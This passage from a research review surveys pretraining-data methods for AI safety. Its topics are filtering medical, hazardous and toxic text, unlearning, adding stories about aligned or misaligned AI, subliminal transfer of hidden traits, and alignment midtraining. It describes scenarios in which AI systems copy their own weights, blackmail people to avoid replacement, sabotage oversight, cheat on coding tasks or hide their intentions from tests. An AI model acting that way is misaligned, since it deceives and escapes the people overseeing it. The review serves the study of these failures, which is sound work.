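One comparison of token filtering and document filtering used models with 521 million parameters, trained on data from which between 3% and 50% of the tokens had been removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions after either kind of filtering. Token filtering had the larger effect on written answers to health questions. In one such answer, a model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

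When Rathi and Radford flipped some token labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the filter's threshold, but this removes more useful text, so the model needs more training to make up for it.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford report that token removal caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine for their largest model. To calculate it, they took the filtered model's loss on medical text and asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

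slowdown = computing used for the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

The filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

The ratio is so large partly because loss falls slowly as computing increases. If ten times as much computing lowers the loss by 10%, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss about 50% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown means one about 17% higher. The 7,000-fold figure also seems to depend on extrapolation. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/870 of the largest model's computing, so 1/7,000 is well below the tested range.

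The slowdown doesn't measure how hard it is to teach the model medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford tested that separately and compared filtering with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method applied after pretraining. RMU fine-tunes a model to lower

‖h(target text) − c · u‖² + α · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here *h* is the model's activations at a chosen layer, *h₀* is those activations before unlearning, *u* is a random direction, and *c* and α are constants. The first term pushes the activations for the target subject towards a meaningless vector, and the second keeps the activations for everything else close to *h₀*.

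RMU left the model with a much higher loss on medical text than filtering did, but that loss dropped steeply as soon as fine-tuning on such text began. To match the unfiltered model, the largest models needed 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. These ratios are a better guide to tamper resistance than the 7,000-fold figure.

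### Why the effect grows with scale

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got larger. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while the gap on subjects they had kept stayed small.

The results from the protein models suggest a reason. As they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models improved 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins and 99% as much on other proteins. They still improved on the removed subject, but more slowly, so a widening gap doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less than smaller ones.

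The trend might not continue forever. Rathi and Radford note that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Their largest models are tiny by current standards, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter models in the Deep Ignorance experiments were less capable than other open models of that size.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A model might need to know something about a dangerous subject to recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

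Document filtering worked badly here. The model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think token removal helped because the model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A linear probe on the filtered models' activations could identify medical tokens almost as well as one on the unfiltered model, but the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse medical questions in general, but might struggle to make it refuse questions on one branch of medicine while answering those on another.

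The explanation applies to specialised knowledge but may not extend to dispositions such as toxicity, because abusive text is mostly made up of ordinary words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

### Training against the removed text

Developers can also use the text they remove. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and periodically trained the model to predict some of those documents worse. They did this with gradient ascent, the reversed training described earlier. With θ for the weights, η for the learning rate and L for the loss, the two kinds of step are, in simplified form:

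- ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(kept text)
- suppression step: θ ← θ + cη · ∇L(removed text)

The constant *c* sets the strength of the suppression step, which Glarou and Jaggi took once every 50 ordinary steps. They removed documents making up 20% of the corpus and used the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and counted how many tokens of this training it needed to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. The table shows results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The first two columns show how much higher each model's loss was than the unfiltered model's on the correct answers to test questions, before any fine-tuning.

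| Method | Medicine | Biology | Tokens to match the unfiltered model | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million | 1.47 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 million | 2.16 |
| DETER | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million | 20.36 |

Undoing DETER took 3 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone in a model with 113 million parameters, 14 times as much at 521 million and about 20 times as much at 1 billion. DETER also did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than token filtering or RMU. However, Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and used a weaker suppression setting for the largest one.

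These amounts are still small compared with the pretraining data. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the largest model was pretrained on roughly 20 billion tokens, so 2.09 million is about 0.01% of the total. For document filtering alone, the figure is about 0.0005%. Both are well below the 0.06% in the Deep Ignorance experiments, but the studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting PubMed papers partly by learning how they are written, whereas answering biology questions requires specific facts.

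The benefit also depends on the test. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning to 0.08% of pretraining, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the model with document filtering alone, but no longer did worse than the token-filtered model.

Before fine-tuning, the DETER model's medical loss was much higher than that of a model that had never seen the documents. This resembles Kaleem's warning sign of suppression. Glarou and Jaggi haven't yet examined whether the model retains hidden medical knowledge or has developed internal representations that make medicine harder to learn. Either way, the model is more resistant on their measure, but that doesn't show that it knows less.

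### Working out what was removed

A model may be able to infer removed facts from the text that remains. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments by Treutlein and others in which fine-tuned models identified a concept from scattered clues, none of which was enough on its own. For example, the distances from an unnamed city to several known cities can together identify it.

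*Under the Influence* (2026) tested something similar by removing the text that supported particular facts and training small models on the rest. The model trained on unfiltered Wikipedia text learned only 261 facts that the filtered model did not. With web text, the number was 52. This is weak evidence that the filtered models inferred the facts, because even the unfiltered Wikipedia model answered only 13.4% of the questions correctly, and some correct answers may have been guesses among the options.

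When Maiwald and colleagues removed only certain families of viruses from the pretraining data of protein models, performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that the models could not easily reconstruct the missing knowledge from related families. On one task, though, further training on permitted data recovered part of the lost ability.

How much filtered knowledge a model can infer from the remaining text probably depends on the subject. A model may be able to work out some reactions from general principles of chemistry, but it won't be able to work out an arbitrary detail that someone discovered by trial and error. A filter could keep that detail out of the model without removing chemistry from the data. A developer who also wanted to stop the model from inferring the reactions would have to remove a much larger amount of useful text.

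### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to filter out because their models were too small to show measurable dangerous capabilities. Medicine has plenty of text, established exams and a closely related field in biology, so researchers can measure both the intended loss of medical knowledge and the side effects. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine for similar reasons.

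Knowledge useful for building a weapon is likely to be narrower than medical knowledge and more mixed up with legitimate science. A filter for medicine can remove a large, recognisable vocabulary, but a dangerous protocol may use the same terms as a harmless one. WMDP's multiple-choice questions measure knowledge related to weapons, rather than the ability to make one or the practical skills needed to carry out an attack, so WMDP is also a stand-in, though a closer one than medicine.

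Most users would want a model to know about medicine, and the same is true of much dangerous knowledge. Vaccine developers, for example, may need the virology that a filter removes. Training a separate model for each group of users would be expensive, so Roland and colleagues added small modules to one model, each devoted to a sensitive subject. Text on that subject always trains its module but only sometimes trains the shared part of the network. The model's developer can then switch off a module for users who shouldn't have access to it.

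Tests of the method covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module reduced knowledge of its subject about as much as filtering did, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore with a small amount of fine-tuning. When only some of the sensitive text had labels, switching off modules removed knowledge much better than filtering did. Anyone who obtained the full weights would also have the modules, so an open release would have to leave them out.

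### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published more detail about filtering than most companies. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models, with and without text that their classifier linked to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. They found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. Their post describes an experiment and does not establish which filters Anthropic uses for its released models.

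OpenAI said in the model card for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the statement and mentions hints of similar filtering for GPT-4o. Stella Biderman, who worked on Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

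The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information among the developer's safety measures. The developer plans to add detection for individual harms, which suggests that Beam had no dedicated filter for subjects such as biological weapons.

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by several leading developers in 2025. In those statements, no developer gave precise details of what text it had removed, how much, by what method, or how it had checked the result. Some published findings also conflict. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomes Anthropic's results as similar to his own team's but finds both hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI.

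Secrecy also makes misuse of filtering harder to detect. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that filters can remove information about historical events or political viewpoints as well as weapons research. Someone who filtered a public dataset could affect models whose developers didn't know about the change.

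## Filtering toxic text and stories about misbehaving AI

Filtering can keep specialised knowledge out of a model, but it may not work as well for dispositions such as abusiveness or deceit. Researchers have tested this by removing either toxic text or stories about misbehaving AI from the pretraining data. Both kinds of filtering made the base model behave somewhat better, but keeping the bad examples or adding good ones sometimes worked better than filtering.

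### Toxicity filters

Developers were filtering toxic text long before they worried about bioweapons. The original version of C4, a widely used web dataset, left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured how such filtering affects a model. They scored documents with the Perspective API, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats and obscenity. They then pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above a chosen threshold.

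Models trained on more strictly filtered data continued provocative prompts with toxic text less often, but they were also worse at recognising toxic text. This matters because online platforms use language models to find abusive posts. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing recognition, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of the data.

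Strict filtering also hurt abilities unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter left 61% of the data and lowered scores on question-answering tests by an average of 2.7%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have had less text to learn from. That can't be the whole reason, because scores rose slightly when a filter for low-quality text removed more than half of the data. Toxic documents probably contain useful material. Books, for example, were the most profane part of another dataset they studied and also among the best written. Leaving out the books made the model less toxic, but worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions.

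Longpre and colleagues used the same classifier to filter the data and to evaluate the models' output. Any kind of abuse it fails to detect would have remained in the data and gone uncounted in the results.

### Toxic text and entangled features

If post-training will suppress toxicity, a developer might want a base model that represents toxicity clearly, even if that model is more toxic at first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, starting with a toy experiment.

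A network can represent a feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in its activation space. When it has more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all *j* other than *i*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the value runs from 0 to 1. The overlap determines how much steering the model along one direction also moves it along the other. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.9 with the direction for informal writing, moving the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves it 9 units away from informality. With an overlap of 0.3, it moves only 3 units away from informality.

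The toy model had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, so at least one feature had to have an entanglement of 0.43 or more. The typical value was about 0.8. The training data came from three artificial sources, one of which supplied less text than the others. Its features were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the typical value as the source's share of the data grew. By analogy, a model that sees very little toxic text may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps heavily with how it represents other things.

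### Training on 4chan

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4 plus text from the forum 4chan, whose share ranged from 0 to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 text the same so that a worse result couldn't come from a lack of clean data.

To test how well the models represented toxicity, researchers trained a linear probe on each attention head to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Attention heads are small units that pass information between tokens. The probes' average accuracy was about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The difference was small, but the 4chan model also had more heads where the probes were especially accurate, which are the ones steering uses.

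The steering method, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations of the 30 most accurate heads away from toxicity. The table compares models trained on data with no 4chan text and with 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, and a higher loss means steering has done more damage to the model's general ability.

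| 4chan text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, as expected from its training data, but steering at any strength made it less toxic than the clean model. The benefit grew as the share of 4chan text rose to about 10%, then shrank, but the steered models remained less toxic than the clean one even at higher shares.

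Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model, so comparing them at similar losses is fairer than comparing them at equal steering strengths. The clean model under strong steering has a loss of 2.88, and the 4chan model under medium steering has a loss of 2.85. At these settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

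The results with DPO are more convincing. After DPO, the model trained with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5 on ToxiGen, compared with 38.9 for the clean model, and 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 29.7. Their losses were almost the same (2.73 and 2.71). Supervised fine-tuning showed the same pattern, but the gain on ToxiGen was less than 2 points.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With only 200 prompts, this gap could be due to chance.

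These small models were trained on at most 26 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3, and all the toxic text came from a single forum. Li and colleagues expect the best share of toxic text to differ for other models and advise developers to find it by experiment. A company that runs its own model can keep the steering switched on, but anyone who downloads the weights can switch it off, which leaves a more toxic model than filtering would have produced.

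### Stories about AI

The same question arises for misalignment, which worries safety researchers more than rudeness does. Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down, both in fiction and in serious discussions of risk. A model might draw on those descriptions when it has to write as an "AI assistant". Tice and colleagues call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by the researcher Alexander Turner.

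To test it, they compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each with 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. The models differed in what they read about AI:

- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same text with most mentions of AI removed.
- The misalignment model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly.
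- The alignment model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well.

The filter was a blocklist that removed any document with a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "RLHF", and any document that combined a word like "robot" with a negative word like "manipulates". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which Tice and colleagues replaced with repeats of other documents. They wanted to miss as little as possible, so the filter also removed a lot of harmless text, including a news report about a public discussion of military ethics. The model trained on the filtered data therefore lacked neutral information about AI as well as the stories about misbehaviour.

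For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI finds a security flaw that would let it copy its own weights to an outside server, and can either use the flaw or report it. The misaligned option always has some appeal, such as more power or protection from being changed.

Language models wrote the synthetic documents from the same questions. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, they wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the aligned action, and about as many in which it chose the misaligned one. The documents included news reports, research papers and film summaries, and made up about 1% of the training text. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether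 the effect would spread to new questions.

The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Adding bad examples had a small effect, and only on questions with matching documents. Another model, trained on filtered data plus the alignment documents, chose the misaligned action on 4% of article questions, so filtering still contributed a little.

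Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did worse than the alignment model because it had learned almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high. Many of the alignment documents describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. Personality test results fit this explanation. The filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy, probably because it had learned little about what an AI would say, so its answers were closer to random.

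### What remained after post-training

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, using data based on the Olmo 3 recipe. With no system prompt, the rates on article questions were 35% for the unfiltered model, 31% for the filtered one, 27% for the misalignment model and 13% for the alignment model. When the models were told in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, the rates were 34%, 28%, 21% and 9%. Post-training narrowed the differences without removing them, and the extra benefit of combining the filter with alignment documents mostly disappeared.

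The alignment model got slightly worse during post-training, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in the post-training data concern toxic or dangerous requests from users, rather than AIs that might deceive people or seek power.

More surprisingly, the misalignment model ended up better behaved than the models that never saw the extra stories. This resembles the 4chan result, and Tice and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that post-training can target a behaviour more easily if the model already represents it well. But the benefit disappeared when the stories were added late in training. The next table shows the rates on article questions before and after post-training for models that read the synthetic documents at different stages.

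| Stage with synthetic documents | Misalignment documents | Alignment documents |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | 51% → 27% | 9% → 13% |
| Midtraining only | 67% → 45% | 6% → 24% |
| A final 1 billion tokens | 74% → 46% | 1% → 15% |

Adding misalignment documents late in training left the finished model worse than the unfiltered one, which scored 35%. The rows differ in more than timing, since the models in the first row were trained on about 11 times as many synthetic tokens as the others. Each result also comes from a single training run, because one model costs about $35,000 to train. The 27% is harder to interpret because the misalignment model's rate dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop. A developer would be unwise to add such stories based on this result.

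### Later fine-tuning

If models show elasticity, the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour that Ji and colleagues reported, further training should bring back the base models' rates. Tice and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, none of it about safety. The rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them, so the unfiltered model kept its modest improvement and the alignment model kept its lead. A smaller preliminary test had seemed to show a return to the earlier rates, but this one did not confirm it.

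Good examples in pretraining changed the model's default behaviour but did not make bad behaviour harder to teach. All four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on the financial advice, the alignment model recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

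General ability fell slightly. The finished alignment model averaged 45% over seven benchmarks, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model and 48% for the filtered one. Adding the documents only at a late stage reduced the drop to about 2 points.

### What the scores measure

Each question had two options, so random answers would give a misalignment rate of 50%. The unfiltered base model's 45% is close to that, so it may reflect confusion as much as a bad disposition. This model also had the strongest tendency to favour one answer position. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, which stops this tendency from favouring either kind of answer but pulls the score towards 50%. If the model ignored the content of a fifth of the questions and chose by position, a true rate of 31% would appear as 35%. A tendency of that size would therefore explain only part of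 the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models.

The late misalignment documents provide the clearest evidence that stories can make a model choose badly, since rates of 67% and 74% are well above chance. The alignment model's 9% rate is equally hard to attribute to guessing.

A model that chooses an option in a test may not act that way. The models were too weak to work as agents, so nobody could check whether the alignment model would report a security flaw. More capable models can also easily tell which answer the tester wants. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1% of the time as a harmless assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. The test therefore can't distinguish a well-meaning capable model from one that hides its intentions. But the models' scores rose substantially after fine-tuning on harmful advice, so the test does respond to known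 misalignment.

The synthetic documents resemble the test because their writers started from the test questions. The result on textbook questions shows that the alignment model had not just memorised answers, but a single model wrote both sets of questions, in the same style and on similar themes. When Tice and colleagues tried texts less similar to the test, the effect was much weaker. One set rewrote classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. These stories may have had less effect because so much of a novel is about other things, or because the documents based on test questions owed much of their success to their similarity to the test.

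Another possible objection is that the content of the documents matters more than when the model reads them. The results for alignment documents support this. Half a billion tokens at the very end of base training led to a final rate of 15%, almost as good as the 13% from ten times as many tokens spread over the whole run. The missing comparison is a model that reads the same documents only after post-training. Without it, the study shows that such documents work, but not that they have to come before post-training. (The next section covers later tests of alignment documents.)

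Researchers also disagree about how much ordinary web text matters. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect usually requires very salient text and little later training against the behaviour. The group publishes scenarios about AI, so it has a stake in the answer. Turner himself said the problem was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

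The scores of other models give the sceptics some support. Olmo 3 7B, which never saw the alignment documents, chose the misaligned option on 15% of article questions after its own, more extensive post-training, close to the alignment model's 13%. Still, the filtered model kept some of its advantage. With the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the finished unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 41% of the time and the filtered one 31%. Mentioning AI had raised the rate in the unfiltered model and barely changed it in the filtered one, as the theory predicts. But the same prompt lowered the rate in Llama 2 and both Olmo models tested, so the effect is not general.

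### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A content filter can only work if the unwanted trait is visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on what was left. The student developed a preference for owls too.

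This matters because developers often train models on other models' output. Most experiments have used harmless traits, such as a favourite animal, but harmful traits might be passed on in the same way.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction. They measure this shift much as one would measure a persona vector, by comparing the average activations under that instruction with those under a neutral one.

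In a given network, that shift makes cats a more likely topic and also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. The student can match those numbers by learning the same shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they added the shift without the instruction, the student still acquired it. Preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer, and adding the corresponding shifts to the original model did not produce those preferences either.

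This would also explain why the effect usually needs a teacher and student that started as the same model. In a different network, the same changes in the numbers would correspond to a different shift. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that the teacher and student must share initial weights and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

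The requirement is not absolute. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on small base models and counted how many students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than every comparison student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median gain of 35 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the two differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between different model families.

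Their results also complicate the claim about shuffling. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, 40 to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

Whether a trait transfers also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets how complex that addition can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student learned from a wolf-loving teacher under a system prompt naming ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1% under a prompt naming Qwen.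 The original model mentioned them in 9%.

Other work disputes that LoRA is necessary. Tang and colleagues produced transfer while training all the weights of a small model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) did the same, using a teacher steered by a direction added to its activations rather than by an instruction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is typically absent when all weights are free to change, but that penalties that limit the change can bring it back. More data strengthens the effect.

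The effect does not always occur, but developers will find it hard to rule out. Filters offer little help. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes earlier work in which no tested defence reliably removed or detected a hidden bias in the data. Using a teacher from a different model family is probably safer, because the transfer was much weaker in those cases.

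In some forms of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token, so there is no teacher text to filter. Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred more consistently this way, and with less training, than through numbers. Excluding 43 spellings of animal names from the calculation greatly reduced the transfer of a preference for bears but did not stop it.

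Testing the teacher first would help, but it can miss important differences. Tang and colleagues trained two teachers to prefer bears, using synthetic documents that stated the preference at the beginning for one teacher and at the end for the other. The two showed about the same preference for bears, but the second passed on much more of it. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend examining the teacher's training data as well as its behaviour.

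## Adding examples of wanted behaviour before post-training

A developer can add good examples to the training text instead of removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues found that adding stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered a base model's misalignment score much more than filtering did. Later studies have tested whether the benefit lasts through heavier training and extends to situations the added text doesn't cover. Some found large improvements and others found almost none. Most of these studies add the text between pretraining and post-training, a step researchers call alignment midtraining.

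### Labels for good and bad text

An early version of the idea added labels instead of documents. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence of the training text with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model learned to predict the labels along with the text. To generate text, they started the model's output with the "good" label.

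By Bayes' rule, an ideal model would then write a sentence with probability

p(sentence | good) ∝ p(sentence) · p(good | sentence)

Suppose 2% of sentences are hostile and the classifier wrongly labels one in twenty of those as good. Prompting the model with the "good" label would then cut the rate of hostile sentences from 2% to about 0.1%. The model has still learned to write hostile sentences and is more likely to write them after a "bad" label, so this method suppresses the behaviour rather than excluding it.

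The labels lowered the average toxicity score of 124-million-parameter models from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and left their general ability about the same. They also reduced leaks of personal information and violations of a Python style guide, though filtering reduced the style violations more. The classifier that labelled the training text also scored the output, so any abuse it missed counted as clean.

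Labelling text from the start worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by up to 1.6 billion tokens of labelled text, about half of the full training budget. Korbak and colleagues concluded that learning good behaviour from the start is more effective than learning bad behaviour and then trying to unlearn it. O'Brien and colleagues relied on a similar principle when they used an invented token to mark a special mode for misbehaviour.

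### Aligned stories before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the stories from Tice and colleagues on a model similar to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. One version was trained on 230,000 stories, or about 340 million tokens, in which an AI chooses the aligned action, another on the same number of stories in which an AI chooses the misaligned action, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it couldn't hide or amplify the effect of the stories.

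On the multiple-choice questions that came with the stories, the three versions ranked in the expected order. All three chose the aligned action far more often than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were even smaller on the textbook questions, which have no matching stories.

Seven chat tests covered behaviours including deception, harmful advice and sabotage of oversight. The versions trained on aligned and misaligned stories scored about the same on five of them. Of the other two, the aligned version did better in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the misaligned version did better on a set of difficult trade-offs affecting human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version without stories on every chat test. On agent tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks,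 the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. Outside the multiple-choice questions, RL changed the scores more than the stories did.

The researchers suggest that stories of either kind make alignment failures more salient to the model, which may help it learn good behaviour during RL. They say they have no good explanation for why the misaligned stories sometimes worked better. Tice and colleagues similarly found that their misalignment model ended up better behaved than the unfiltered one.

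OpenAI describes the results as preliminary. The test used one kind of document, 340 million tokens may be too few, and text added earlier might have a more lasting effect. The stories might also make models better at recognising tests, in which case a higher score wouldn't mean better behaviour.

### Two motives that fit the same examples

Developers hope that midtraining will determine which behaviour a model learns when its post-training examples fit more than one. For example, if those examples are consistent with both honesty and a wish to please, midtraining on documents about honest assistants might make the model more likely to learn honesty. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sets up a simple version of this situation.

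The model works as a clerk who assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world, and it could follow either of two motives. Under the Charter motive, it applies rules about skill, workload and whose turn it is, regardless of cost. Under the Coin motive, it hires the cheapest crew. Midtraining used invented manuals, memos and news articles about AI clerks who follow one of the two motives. The models then learned to follow instructions and trained on 8,192 example assignments in which both motives lead to the same choice of crew. The test used assignments in which the motives lead to different choices.

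The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter crew after 190 million tokens of midtraining. For the last two columns, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with assignments that fit only one motive.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour Coin | 2% favour Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
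| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Coin | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the model saw only ambiguous examples, the documents largely determined its motive. But 164 examples of choosing the cheapest crew, totalling fewer than 200,000 tokens, cut Charter choices from 90% to 13%. Even with midtraining increased to 1 billion tokens, Charter choices were only 17% after the same examples.

The 2% of examples that favoured Coin were the only fine-tuning evidence about which motive to follow, because the other 8,028 fit both. This makes the result less surprising. Baines and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which 10% of the examples favoured each motive and 80% fit both, but most of the benefit of midtraining still disappeared.

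The documents sometimes had a stronger effect. Baines and colleagues write that the 2% reversed the preference in both directions, but the Coin model still chose the Coin crew slightly more often than the Charter crew (46% against 38%). It chose the Charter crew only half as often as the model midtrained on unrelated text.

The two Charter models, with and without the 164 Coin examples, were almost indistinguishable in conversation. They knew the rules equally well, recited them equally often and were about equally likely to say that rules should come before profit. A developer who tested the models only by talking to them would miss the difference, which appeared when the researchers varied prices. As the Charter crew became more expensive, the model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing it, while the model with the Coin examples increasingly switched to the cheaper crew.

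### Rules that fine-tuning doesn't demonstrate

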